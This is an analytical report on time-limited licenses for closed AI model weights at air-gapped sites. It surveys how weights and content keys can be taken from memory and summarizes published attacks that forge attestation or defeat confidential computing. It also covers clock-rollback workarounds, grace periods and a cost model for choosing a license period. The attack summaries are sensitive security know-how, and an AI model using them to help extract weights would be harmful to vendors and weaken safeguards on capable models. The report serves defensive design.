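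The meter protects a chip better than it protects a model. An owner has to defeat the lock on each chip separately, but a customer who copies the content key or the unencrypted weights out of memory once can run the model elsewhere without any counter.

Hardware could eventually close some of this gap. Petrie suggests that future security blocks could accept licenses for specific model weights. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them. They cite an estimate that developing it would take one to five years of research. A vendor could then build the usage limit into the only chips able to run the model.

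## Taking keys or weights from a running system

A machine running a model must keep the decrypted weights in memory, and it needs the content key to decrypt them. Someone who copies the key or the weights no longer needs a license to use the model.

The key is much easier to carry away than the weights. A person can write down its 32 bytes as 64 letters and digits, while copying 500 gigabytes of weights over a one-gigabit link takes more than an hour.

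One success is enough, because neither copy has an end date. A short license period only limits how long the customer has to try.

Model providers often won't deploy their weights where another organization's administrators could inspect them, according to VAST Data (2026), a storage company that sells a product to address this problem.

### Who can reach each kind of memory

While a model loads, the content key and parts of the weights are in main memory. The processor decrypts the weights and sends them over a link called PCIe to the GPUs, which store them in their own memory. A large model usually needs several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over another link, such as Nvidia's NVLink.

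The table shows who can reach these places on an ordinary server. The administrator works through software. The technician can open the case and attach equipment. The thief takes the whole machine, which loses power on the way.

| Place | Administrator | Technician with the machine open | Thief with the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | Can copy the encrypted weights and the wrapped key | Can copy the same files | Has the same files |
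| Main memory | Can read the content key and the weights passing through | Can read them with special equipment | Finds it empty, unless very quick |
| Inside the processor | Can pause the program and read what it is working on | Would need a laboratory | Finds it empty |
| Links to and between GPUs | Can read the data at either end | Could tap them with expensive equipment | Finds no data moving |
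| GPU memory | Can read all the weights | Would need a laboratory | Finds it empty |

A customer who wants to keep using a model after the license ends can act as both administrator and technician. If a stolen machine restarts and unlocks the model by itself, the thief has the same access as the customer, without colleagues watching.

After a crash, an operating system may save the contents of memory to a file on disk so that engineers can find the fault. That file might include the content key, so a careful vendor turns this feature off.

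### Models taken from phones

Researchers have measured this problem mostly on phones, where app developers ship small models to millions of people they can't control. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Of the 1,468 apps that ran machine-learning models on the phone, 602 (41%) stored the models without encryption.

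For the encrypted models, the researchers ran the apps on a phone and searched its memory for the decrypted model. They deliberately used simple tools to find out what a knowledgeable but not very skilled attacker could do. They report success with 66% of the apps that protected their models. They also give a lower figure of 43%, or 347 apps, which contain 18 different models between them. The higher figure probably covers only the apps they ran.

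Some developers had added protection by encrypting a model several times or by encrypting the program code as well. Sun and colleagues still found these models unencrypted in memory, because the app had to remove every layer of encryption before it could use the model.

Later studies found memory extraction harder to do in bulk. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and obtained 16,500 models. Taking models from the app's own files worked for about 49% of them. Extraction from memory worked in a test setting but often failed on real apps, because the researchers couldn't reproduce conditions across apps. The review also covers DeMistify, a tool that automatically writes the code needed to reuse an app's model. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

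The failures matter less for a frontier model because a researcher testing thousands of apps has to move on when one crashes, while a customer with a single valuable model can spend months on it. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of an Android component that runs AI on the phone, concludes that people with privileged access can get around model encryption while the model loads. An administrator of an air-gapped server has that access from the start.

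Phone models are far smaller than frontier models, and none of these studies tested a large server. But an ordinary server also has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, so a skilled administrator has the same opportunity to take them.

### Memory that outlasts the power

Ordinary memory chips need power to keep their contents, but the contents fade over seconds after the power goes off, and cooling the chips extends this to minutes or longer. Engineers had long assumed that switching a computer off erased everything at once, until a group led by researchers at Princeton University showed otherwise in 2008. The group recovered keys for several widely used disk-encryption products from computers that had just been switched off or restarted, a method that became known as a cold-boot attack.

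Processors for confidential computing largely solve this problem by encrypting main memory. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the encryption key as ephemeral, meaning short-lived. The processor keeps the key inside the chip and loses it when the power goes off, so a thief who pulls the memory out of a stolen server gets only data they can't decrypt.

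### Confidential computing on GPUs

Encrypting main memory gives only partial protection, since the weights spend most of their time on the GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection to the GPUs. The GPU starts in a confidential state, and the system encrypts the PCIe link and the NVLink connections. The GPU releases the keys for these connections only after the processor and the GPU have each proved what they are running, a process called attestation.

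Older hardware such as Nvidia's H100 offers less protection. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts data on the PCIe link but leaves its own memory and NVLink unprotected. A vendor that splits a large model across several H100s must therefore route data between them through the main processor.

Researchers disagree about whether Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Blackwell's B100 does. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that Nvidia's hardware controls which programs may read this memory but stores the weights there unencrypted, since decrypting them on every access would slow the model too much. *CloakLM* is probably right, because it is more recent and gives a technical reason, while the earlier study's researchers couldn't get a B100 with memory encryption to test.

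Outsiders can't easily tell whether GPU memory is encrypted. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, found that the company keeps most of the system's components closed. Dell advertises that its Gemini servers keep models and data encrypted "all the way from system memory to GPU memory", but this could be true even if the GPU memory itself is not encrypted.

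A technician gains little from GPU memory being unencrypted, because the memory chips are in the same package as the GPU, leaving no slot for a listening device. The larger danger is a flaw that lets one program read another's data. *GPUBreach* (2026) demonstrated such a flaw on a desktop or workstation GPU using Rowhammer, a technique that changes stored bits by repeatedly accessing the memory next to them. The attacking program recovered another program's private key in 44 of 1,000 runs, although each key was in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, compared with months for a model's weights.

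### Three physical attacks in 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the motherboard. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, but the new attacks cost far less.

| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
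|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

WireTap requires physical access to the server and uses second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted the key within 45 minutes.

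Battering RAM, an attack from researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, gives access to memory that the processor should protect. KU Leuven says that data center maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel and takes about three minutes, according to a report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). A customer who owns the server already has both kinds of access, which an outside thief might struggle to get on a machine in use.

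All three attacks exploit the fact that server processors produce the same encrypted result whenever a program writes the same data to the same memory address. WireTap and TEE.fail only watch the memory traffic, where repetitions reveal what the processor is working on. Battering RAM redirects memory addresses to reach protected data. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers resisted such attacks because they varied the encryption with each write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave that up on servers to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel has told them that it can't fix the encryption on existing chips with a software update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a fix needs new hardware.

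Intel and AMD both treat such physical attacks as out of scope for their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no mitigations.

That position makes some sense for a cloud. *TEE Anchor* points out that an attacker has to install the device on the machine itself, so a guarded data center offers protection. On an air-gapped site, though, the guards may keep thieves out, but they work for the customer and won't stop the customer from opening a server.

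None of the three attacks copied a large language model. An earlier attack, HyperTheft, extracted model weights in 2024 by observing patterns in encrypted memory, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. But stolen attestation keys are probably the greater danger to a licensed model, because an attacker with one may be able to obtain the content key without searching memory for it.

### What a leaked attestation key makes possible

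Attestation works only if nothing but genuine hardware can sign a statement about the code it is running. Chuang and colleagues used the Intel key they had stolen to sign false statements that unprotected programs were protected. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. By combining the two, they ran GPU workloads outside any protected environment while still passing Nvidia's checks. The applications they defeated included an interface to a language model.

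The vendor's key server, or a sealed device that does the same job on the customer's premises, receives a statement with a valid signature and releases the licensed model's content key. It can't detect that the recipient is the customer's own program, which saves the key and ignores the end date.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to obtain an even more powerful secret from an AMD EPYC Milan processor. Milan was the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP protection for virtual machines. Each chip has a secret number called the root seed, from which AMD derives a different signing key for each firmware version. The derivation uses a hash chain like the one for monthly keys, so anyone with a newer version's key can compute the older ones, but not the reverse.

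The design is meant to contain the damage from old bugs. If an attacker breaks into outdated firmware and takes its signing key, that key can't sign as the repaired version, so a verifier can reject the attacker by requiring the repaired version. But Shen and Qin found a way to reach the root seed from outdated firmware. With the seed, an attacker can calculate the signing key for any version and forge a statement that the chip is up to date.

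Their attacker controls all of the server's software and can replace its firmware, but never needs to attach a device to the memory. The chipmakers' exclusion of physical attacks therefore doesn't cover this case. An administrator on an air-gapped site could have the same control.

Shen and Qin reported the final step to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. This answer is weak, because AMD introduced the versioned keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not undermine new firmware. However, Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so a vendor can avoid it by requiring a newer processor generation.

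### Revoking a key on an isolated site

A vendor with a network connection can respond to a leaked key by refusing all statements signed with it. On an air-gapped site, the device that checks attestation can reject only the leaked keys on the last list that someone carried in.

Suppose the bank's license runs for all of 2027. An attestation key leaks in March, and the chipmaker revokes it on April 1. If the bank receives a new revocation list only with its next license, the device on its premises will accept forged statements for nine more months. With monthly licenses, the delay would be at most about a month. But if the bank used a forged statement in March, it already has the content key, and updating the list won't undo that.

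Revocation also depends on someone discovering the leak. Academic researchers report their findings to the chipmaker, but a customer who takes a key from a server in a locked room has no reason to tell anyone, and the site sends the vendor no data that might reveal the leak.

The vendor can limit the damage by accepting statements only from processors on an approved list. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are adopting such lists, as well as checks that a machine is in a trusted data center. A location check adds little when the customer owns the data center. The list is more useful because a key bought from someone who attacked another machine would no longer work, so the customer would have to attack the processor that the vendor registered.

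Attestation is still worth having on an isolated site because it prevents an administrator without a leaked key from removing the date check and still getting the content key. Its strength depends on how hard it is to extract the signing key from the customer's own hardware. The 2025 attacks did this on several recent Intel processors with equipment costing less than $1,000.

### Gemini on Cirrascale's appliance

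A vendor can also design a machine so that access ends when the power fails or someone tampers with it. Cirrascale announced such an appliance for Google's Gemini in April 2026. It is a Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs, and either the customer or Cirrascale owns the hardware. Cirrascale (2026) says Gemini can run in connected and fully air-gapped environments.

In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said the model is held only in volatile memory, so "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone". He also said that if someone violates the confidential-computing protections, the machine switches itself off, records a marker and then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) gives a similar account but also relies on Cirrascale,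 so it isn't independent confirmation that the protections work.

The appliance has to connect to Google briefly to receive a new version of Gemini. Driggers says it can do this over a private connection. For customers who can never allow that, Cirrascale replaces the whole server with one that contains the new version, and it erases the old server.

Driggers didn't explain how the model comes back after an ordinary power cut. If the disk holds no copy, the customer would need another connection or another server, which would be a serious weakness for a site that depends on the model. The appliance might instead keep an encrypted copy on disk and unlock it at startup. In that case, losing power erases only the decrypted weights, and access continues as long as the machine can still get the key.

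The two designs would affect an overstaying customer very differently. If every restart required the vendor's help, the vendor could end access by refusing to help, and the customer could keep the model only by keeping the machine on. Backup batteries would cover most power cuts, but maintenance and broken parts would eventually force a restart. If restarts came at random, once every six months on average, the vendor would wait an average of six months for access to end. A one-year license would give the same average wait but limit it to a year.

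If the appliance can restart by itself, losing power doesn't stop the customer from using the model, so the vendor still needs an expiry date, which Driggers didn't mention.

Requiring a connection at each restart would also let Google check the machine against the latest list of leaked attestation keys before sending the content key, which an isolated verifier can't do. Driggers didn't say whether Google does this check when the appliance connects for a new version.

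The design protects best against theft. A thief who unplugs the server loses the decrypted weights, and memory encryption prevents a cold-boot attack on main memory. The tamper response is harder to judge. The 2025 attacks involved a device inside the case, and Driggers didn't say whether the appliance can detect someone opening the case or whether a sensor keeps working while the machine is unplugged.

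### Comparing the defenses

A hardware security module protects against someone who has copied only the disk, but it normally releases the unwrapped content key to the server, where an administrator can read it.

A vendor could have the module decrypt the weights so that the content key stays inside it. At 100 megabytes per second, a 500-gigabyte model would take 83 minutes to load. The administrator could still copy the weights as they left the module, since the GPUs need them unencrypted.

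Another defense is to keep the content key in memory only briefly. If loading the model takes 100 seconds, the program can then erase the key, which stays out of memory for the rest of the year if the machine keeps running. This takes little effort, and every vendor should do it. But an administrator can restart the machine at any time, and each restart puts the same key back in memory.

The numbers from *GPUBreach* illustrate why repetition matters. The private keys in that experiment were in memory for less than a millisecond, and the attack caught one in 4.4% of runs. If an attack on a content key had the same chance of success at each restart, and each attempt was independent, the chance of success after n restarts would be

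1 − 0.956ⁿ.

That passes 50% after 16 restarts and reaches about 99% after 100. A session key is less exposed to this because it protects only one conversation, whereas a content key has to stay the same for as long as the encrypted file does. Erasing the key also does not protect the weights, which remain in GPU memory.

Confidential computing on both the processor and the GPUs is the only one of these defenses that protects the weights while the model runs.

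| Defense | Administrator | Technician with the machine open | Thief with the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module | Doesn't stop them from reading the key or weights on the server | Doesn't protect the server's memory | Stops them if the module needs a password or card after losing power |
| Erasing the content key after loading | Gives them less time to take the key, but leaves the weights exposed | Same | Leaves no key in memory, but the machine may load it again at startup |
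| Confidential computing on processor and GPUs | Stops them, unless the hardware or software has a flaw | Doesn't reliably stop them on processors open to the 2025 attacks | Stops them from reading leftover memory, but not from attacking the machine later |
| Shutdown on loss of power or tampering | Has little effect if they leave the machine running | Stops them only if a sensor detects the intrusion | Stops them if the machine can't reload the model by itself |

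These defenses work best together. A vendor could use confidential computing against the administrator, a sealed case with sensors against the technician, and a module that needs a password at startup against the thief. The customer who refuses to stop using the model is still the hardest to defend against, because that customer knows the password, controls the building and can spend months trying to open the case.

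Giving each customer a separate content key can prevent one dishonest customer from exposing other customers' model files. Chuang and colleagues showed the danger of sharing a key when they tested Secret, a blockchain network whose participants all store the same master key in protected memory. They extracted a private key from one participant's machine and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the entire network. Even with separate keys, a customer who decrypts one copy can pass on the weights.

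## When a license lapses: outages, warnings and grace periods

Vendors use clock checks, counters and confidential computing to stop dishonest customers and thieves, but the license also expires for an honest customer who renews late. How the vendor programmed the software determines what it does next.

### What software can do at expiry

The strictest option is to stop at once. When the license expires, the program clears the weights from memory, even in the middle of an answer. A more lenient option is to finish the work in progress but accept no new requests. This makes little difference to a chat reply that takes ten seconds, but it can save an automated task that has been running for hours. The vendor has to cap the extra time, or a customer could start a very long task on the last day and keep using the model after the license expires.

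Some programs won't start after their license expires but leave an already loaded model running. VMware's server software treats virtual machines similarly. Broadcom's *Impact of vCenter/ESXi license expiration* confirms that a stopped virtual machine can't be started again after expiry.

Nvidia licenses software that lets several virtual machines share a GPU, and companies use it to run AI models. Nvidia says a virtual machine that gets no license at startup works at full capability for 20 minutes, and one that loses contact with the license server does so for seven days by default. Computing speed then drops to an idle level until the machine gets a valid license. For version 16 of the software, Nvidia says programs that use CUDA, its platform on which most large models run, slow down after 20 minutes without a license, and CUDA stops working after 24 hours.

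Severely slowing a large model is close to stopping it. If a model that writes 50 tokens per second drops to one, a 500-token answer takes more than eight minutes instead of ten seconds.

The mildest programs only display a warning when a license lapses. A vendor can also end support without disabling the software, as happens when the support contract for a permanent VMware license runs out. Broadcom's *Perpetual License Functionality After Support and Subscription (SnS) Expiration* says that everything keeps running, but the customer can't open support requests or download new versions.

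Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarize patient records, a bank uses one to screen payments for fraud, and a military unit uses one to translate radio messages.

| What the software does at expiry | Hospital | Bank | Military unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | Doctors go back to reading full records in the middle of a shift | Payments wait for human checks or go through unscreened | Translation ends, possibly during an operation |
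| Finishes current work | Doctors get the summaries they have already requested | The current batch clears and the next one waits | The unit gets the message in progress and nothing after it |
| Refuses to start | No effect until a restart, perhaps at night with few technicians on duty | No effect until planned maintenance, when technicians are there | No effect until the unit moves and has to switch the machine off |
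| Slows down | Staff can save the model for urgent cases | Unscreened payments pile up during the day | Short messages are still useful, but long ones arrive too late |
| Only warns | No effect on patients | Auditors may object to unlicensed software | No effect on the operation |

After a cyberattack, Brockton Hospital in Massachusetts continued inpatient care with handwritten records and faxed documents, but ambulances went to other hospitals (Boston Globe, 2026). If staff still knew how to do the work without the model, an expired model license would probably cause less disruption, because it would take away one tool and leave the records available.

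### Outages caused by a date

The failures described here all happened in ordinary software and equipment, not AI models, but a model server depends on similar software with similar expiry dates.

At 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, customers of the British phone company O2 lost mobile data when a security certificate in the network's Ericsson software expired. A security certificate is a signed file that certifies a public key until a set date. The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by the British communications regulator Ofcom. Finding a fix took about 12 hours. O2 then restored service in stages so that returning traffic wouldn't overload the network.

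Japan's SoftBank lost service too, and iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* reports that the outages hit tens of millions of subscribers across the two networks. Ericsson apologized in a statement quoted in IT-Online's *Ericsson working to restore O2 services in the UK* (2018) and said its initial analysis pointed to an expired certificate in two versions of the software.

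Ericsson had hardcoded the certificate, or built it into the program, and had not told O2 that this was a risk. Ofcom concluded that O2's testing was robust but was not designed to find an error of this kind. Ordinary tests pass until the certificate expires, so a tester would have to set a machine's clock ahead to find the fault. With a licensed model, this needs a separate test machine, because correcting the clock afterward would look like clock rollback.

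A spare server doesn't prevent an outage if its license expires on the same date as the main server's. A hospital with two model servers should therefore ask for licenses that expire in different months.

On August 12, 2008, VMware customers found that they couldn't start virtual machines because developers had mistakenly left a time limit switched on in an update to the company's ESX server software. Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected, according to eWeek's *VMware ESX Update Causing Disruptions*.

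VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) gives customers two workarounds: not installing the update, and setting the server's date back to before August 12. The company warned that a false date could break databases, mail servers and other systems that took their time from the server. Customers were also sharing the date workaround on VMware's forum. The notice includes a question about whether VMware could release a patch within the hour that opened a "licensing backdoor". VMware replied that its code had no such backdoor.

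### Lapses that appear at the next restart

A certificate in several models of Cisco's vEdge routers expired on May 9, 2023. Routers that stayed on could keep passing traffic for a limited time, but any that restarted couldn't reconnect to the network. Cisco's *Identify vEdge Certificate Expired on May 9th 2023* therefore told customers not to restart their routers before installing the fix. A customer with two data centers connected by these routers wrote on Cisco's forum that it might have to notify the FDIC, a US bank regulator (Cisco Community, 2023).

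A model license can also lapse unnoticed if it is checked only at startup. Suppose a hospital's license ends on January 1, but the model keeps running until a power cut on March 14. When the power returns, the model doesn't load. The technician on duty will probably look for damage from the power cut, and may restart other servers. Any models on those servers whose licenses have also expired will then stop working too. An hourly check would have revealed the problem on January 1, when the person who handles renewals was more likely to be thinking about it.

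For routers that had already restarted, Cisco told customers to set the clock back to May 5, wait a few minutes for the router to recover its identity, and then correct the date. Users found the same workaround in January 2026, when a certificate expired in Logitech's Mac software for mice and keyboards. Cult of Mac reports that setting the date back to January 5 made the software work again.

Customers of VMware, Cisco and Logitech could all get their products working again by setting a machine's clock to a false date. A model license with good protection against clock rollback prevents this, even for honest customers. The better the protection, the more customers need another way to keep the model running when a renewal is late.

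### When an expired license blocks its own repair

On January 7, an expired certificate stopped Logitech's programs for customizing its mice and keyboards from loading, though the devices still worked. Logitech's *macOS Certificate Issues ITDM Support FAQs* explains that the expired certificate also blocked the updater, so customers had to install the repaired version separately. The programs failed on computers without a network connection too.

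Logitech changed the check to require only that the certificate was valid when the company built the program. An AI vendor can do the same with the certificates for its own software, so that the license's end date is the only date designed to stop the model.

Broadcom documents a worse problem in version 9.0 of VMware Cloud Foundation. VCF Operations, the program that assigns licenses, runs in a virtual machine. If the servers' evaluation licenses expire before that program is running, the servers can't start it, and they can't get new licenses without it. The fix in Broadcom's *Error* is to reinstall one server, which starts a new 60-day evaluation period, and run the program there. Broadcom's *Cannot apply licences to ESXi hosts and vCenter 9.0* confirms that servers with expired licenses can't get new ones while VCF Operations is down.

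Version 9.1 tolerates some failures better. Existing licenses stay active if the license server stops, according to Broadcom's *Impact and Monitoring of VCF Operations 9.1 and License Server Downtime*. But a renewal that comes due while the server is down will fail.

The vendor of a closed model can avoid this trap by letting the program that imports licenses run without a valid license. The program must still be able to write a request file and accept the reply after the end date. Granting a new evaluation period with every reinstallation would be a poor fix for such a vendor, because a customer whose license has expired could keep using the model by reinstalling it every 60 days.

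In 2026, the app for Philips's Lumify ultrasound probe sometimes failed to recognize a probe that the customer had already registered. The probe plugs into a phone or tablet, and when this fault occurs, the app blocks scanning until someone registers the probe again over Wi-Fi or a cellular connection. The fault can stop scanning even though the registration has no end date. Newsroom America's *FDA Early Alert* (2026) reports that the risk is greatest in ambulances, aircraft and field settings, because they may have no signal.

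Philips had reported eight serious injuries and four deaths by September 29. The alert also covers an unstable cable connection, so the registration fault may not have caused all of them. Recall Atlas' *Philips Ultrasound, LLC recalls Philips Lumify Diagnostic Ultrasound System* (2026) lists the recall as Class I, the most serious category used by the US medical device regulator, the FDA. A military medic whose software needs a new license faces much the same difficulty as an ambulance crew without a signal.

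### How often renewals fail

Let n be the number of sites, T the license period in years and p the chance of missing each renewal. The sites go through n / T renewals a year, so the expected number of lapses a year is

n × p / T.

The table assumes 50 sites and p = 0.5%, an invented figure.

| License period | Renewals a year | Expected lapses a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 600 | 3 |
| 180 days | 101 | 0.5 |
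| 1 year | 50 | 0.25 |
| 3 years | 17 | 0.08 |

If the renewals are independent, the chance of at least one lapse across all sites in a given year is 95% with monthly licenses and 22% with annual ones. A single site with monthly licenses would have a lapse about once every 17 years, so a vendor or a hospital chain is much more likely to notice the problem than one hospital is.

The formula uses the same p for every license period, which may overstate how often short licenses lapse compared with long ones. Staff who renew every month get practice, while an annual renewal may fall to someone who has never done it. But for annual licenses to lapse as often as monthly ones, staff would have to miss 6% of annual renewals, 12 times the rate for monthly renewals. Lapses can also cluster without changing the long-run average. If one courier serves all 50 sites and falls ill, many licenses may lapse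 in the same week.

Automatic renewal can fail without anyone noticing. An incident report hosted by Mozilla (2026) describes a lapse at Certainly, a company that issues certificates. Starting on June 25, 2026, its system failed to renew the certificates for some sample websites because another program had changed, and it went back to using expired ones. Staff noticed on July 1 during a monthly review. Certainly had improved its monitoring after the same sites were down for 49 hours in May 2025.

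In a survey by DigiCert (2026), more than a third of organizations said an expired certificate had caused an outage in the past year. DigiCert sells certificates and tools for managing them, so it benefits from making the problem look large. The figure also counts organizations rather than renewals, so it doesn't give a value for p.

### What extra time costs the vendor

Warnings are the least risky remedy because they don't extend anyone's access. The program can show the days remaining with every answer, as Roboflow's software did, and send alerts to the site's own alarm system. Three days' notice, as in the Azure container case, is too short if a renewal takes a week. The vendor can also phone the customer, since it knows when each license it issued will end, even if the site sends no data out.

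When the vendor sends the next license before the old one ends, the two overlap and staff have time to retry a failed renewal. Early delivery also lengthens the vendor's average wait to end access. If each license lasts L days and the next one arrives v days early, that wait rises from L/2 to v + L/2 days. For 30-day licenses delivered 14 days early, it is 29 days instead of 15.

VMware customers can create a similar reserve themselves, because Broadcom lets them renew their 180-day licenses at any time. A customer who renews every 90 days always has at least 90 days left, except near the end of the contract. Under that schedule, Broadcom would wait 135 days on average for the license to run out, compared with 90 if the customer always renewed at the last moment.

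Delivering licenses early can prevent many more lapses than making them longer, for the same loss of vendor control. A 58-day license renewed at the last moment also leaves 29 days of access on average. Across the 50 sites, 58-day licenses would lapse about 1.6 times a year. With monthly licenses delivered two weeks early, staff would miss three deliveries a year but have time to try again. If the second attempt also failed 0.5% of the time, the sites would have one lapse about every 67 years.

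That result holds only if the second failure is independent of the first. If half of the missed deliveries come from a problem that takes more than two weeks to fix, such as an unsigned contract, 1.5 licenses a year still lapse, and early delivery is hardly better than the 58-day license.

A grace period lets the model run for another g days after the end date without any delivery, and it raises the vendor's average wait to L/2 + g. Customers who know about the grace period may treat its last day as the real deadline. If the model works normally and shows no warning during those days, the outage will still come as a surprise, g days later.

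The grace period should start at the license's end date. Nvidia's 20-minute grace period starts when the virtual machine does. If every restart brings another 20 minutes, and starting the machine and loading the model takes four, a customer without a license could keep restarting the machine and use the model for 16 minutes out of every 20.

A vendor can also leave a sealed emergency license on site, for example in a safe. The simplest kind is valid for the 14 days after the current license ends, and the vendor replaces it at each renewal. A license that lasts for 14 days from first use is more flexible, but the program has to store a record of that first use where nobody can replace it with an older copy. An inspector can tell from the seal whether someone has opened the emergency license, but the seal doesn't stop a customer from using it.

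To keep control, the vendor can encrypt the emergency license with a code and read the code out over the phone after checking who is calling. A strong code needs only 26 characters, made up of letters and digits. This suits a bank but is a poor fit for a military unit, which may need the license precisely when it can't call anyone.

| Remedy | Extra access for an overstaying customer | Extra access for a thief with the machine |
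|---|---|---|
| Warnings | None | None |
| Next license installed 14 days early | 14 days | 14 days |
| 7-day grace period | 7 days | 7 days |
| 14-day emergency license in a safe | 14 days | None, unless the thief also takes the license |
| Emergency license with a phone code | None without the vendor's consent | None, unless the thief deceives the vendor |
| Slowing the model instead of stopping it | Slow use without limit | Slow use without limit |

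A vendor that combined 30-day licenses with early delivery, the grace period and the license in the safe would wait an average of 50 days for an overstaying customer's access to end. It would wait just as long with a 100-day license and none of these remedies.

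## Why license periods grow longer and keys become perpetual

A customer behind an air gap usually wants a license that lasts years, while a vendor of closed weights has reason to want one that lasts weeks. The terms of the products described so far mostly favor customers. Microsoft sells its disconnected AI containers by the year. Broadcom's VMware licenses last up to 180 days, and for its most isolated customers the software keeps working after the subscription ends.

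### Why customers want long licenses

An outage is the most visible risk of a short license, and with monthly renewals, staff could cause one by mistake at any of twelve points in the year. Moving the files is also steady work. Each renewal needs a request and a reply, and both are inspected, so a monthly license requires 24 inspections a year, compared with two for an annual license. Whoever approves an outgoing file takes the blame if it contains secrets, and has little reason to hurry.

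A customer that meets all its obligations can still lose the model if the vendor won't renew. A bank whose fraud checks will stop on December 31 without a renewal has little leverage over the price in November. The vendor may also be forbidden to renew. A ministry outside the United States that runs an American model depends on the US government to keep allowing the export. If its license lasts a month, a new export ban shuts the model down within weeks. With a perpetual license, the ministry would lose updates and support but keep the model.

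### Why vendors agree

Short licenses cost the vendor money too. A vendor with 1,000 air-gapped sites would handle 12,000 renewal requests a year with monthly licenses and 1,000 with annual ones. Someone has to check the payment for each request, and a failed renewal leads to an urgent support call.

Lost sales probably matter more. The customer can go to a rival that offers longer licenses, or download an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off. Suppose a site brings in $2 million of profit a year, and halving the license period would spare the vendor $25,000 a year in harm from unwanted access. The shorter period costs the vendor more than it saves if it raises the yearly chance of losing the customer by more than 1.25 percentage points.

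People also notice outages much more easily than overstaying. Hospital staff know when a model stops working, but the vendor may never find out that a former customer is still running one behind an air gap. A manager reviewing the license period will therefore see many complaints about lapses and no reports of overstaying, even if overstaying does more damage.

### The case for short periods

A vendor has good reason to start a new customer on short license periods, because it can offer a longer license at renewal but can't take back a three-year license that is already behind an air gap.

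A longer license also gives a thief more time to use a stolen server. A thief who steals a server at a random point in a three-year license gets 18 months of use on average, compared with 15 days for a monthly license. If the model could help someone plan cyberattacks or build weapons, even a small chance of theft might justify frequent courier deliveries. Regular renewals benefit the customer too, because the same delivery can carry fixes for known flaws and new lists of leaked attestation keys.

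The web has moved toward shorter periods. In 2025, browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate in steps, from 398 days to 47 by 2029. A short life limits the damage when someone steals a certificate's private key. Websites can renew this often because software does it over the internet with almost no effort. Each renewal takes far more work at an air-gapped site, so weighing that work against the damage from a stolen key can lead to a much longer period.

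### A model of the best license period

A simple formula can balance these costs. Let T be the license period in years and c the cost of one renewal, including staff time and the risk of an outage. The site renews 1/T times a year, so renewals cost c/T per year.

Let r be the number of events per year after which the vendor wants access to end, such as a theft, serious misuse or an export ban. Let h be the harm from one year of continued access. An event at a random moment leaves T/2 years on the license on average, so the expected harm is r·h·T/2 per year. Adding the two gives

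yearly cost = c/T + r·h·T/2.

A longer period shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + r·h/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(r·h)).

The inputs below are assumptions chosen to show how the formula behaves. Suppose such an event happens at a site once every 20 years, so r = 0.05, and a year of unwanted access does $2 million of harm. Then r·h is $100,000 per year. Each renewal costs $5,000 in staff time and has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage.

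If an outage costs $3 million, c is $5,000 + $15,000 = $20,000, and the best license period is about 0.63 years, or 231 days. If an outage costs $13 million, c is $70,000 and the best period is about 1.18 years.

| License period | Yearly cost if c = $20,000 | Yearly cost if c = $70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $244,000 | $844,000 |
| 6 months | $65,000 | $165,000 |
| 1 year | $70,000 | $120,000 |
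| 3 years | $157,000 | $173,000 |

A vendor doesn't need precise inputs, because doubling or halving the best period raises the total cost by only 25%. With these numbers, a one-year license is sensible in both columns and a monthly license is a poor choice.

Expiry can't stop anyone who has extracted the weights, so the license period affects only events that don't involve extraction. If half of the events involve extraction, r·h in the formula falls to $50,000, and the best period with the costlier outages rises from 1.18 years to 1.67. If nine in ten do, the best period is 3.74 years. Weak protection for the weights is therefore a reason to choose longer licenses, since renewals prevent less for the same cost.

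### What the model leaves out

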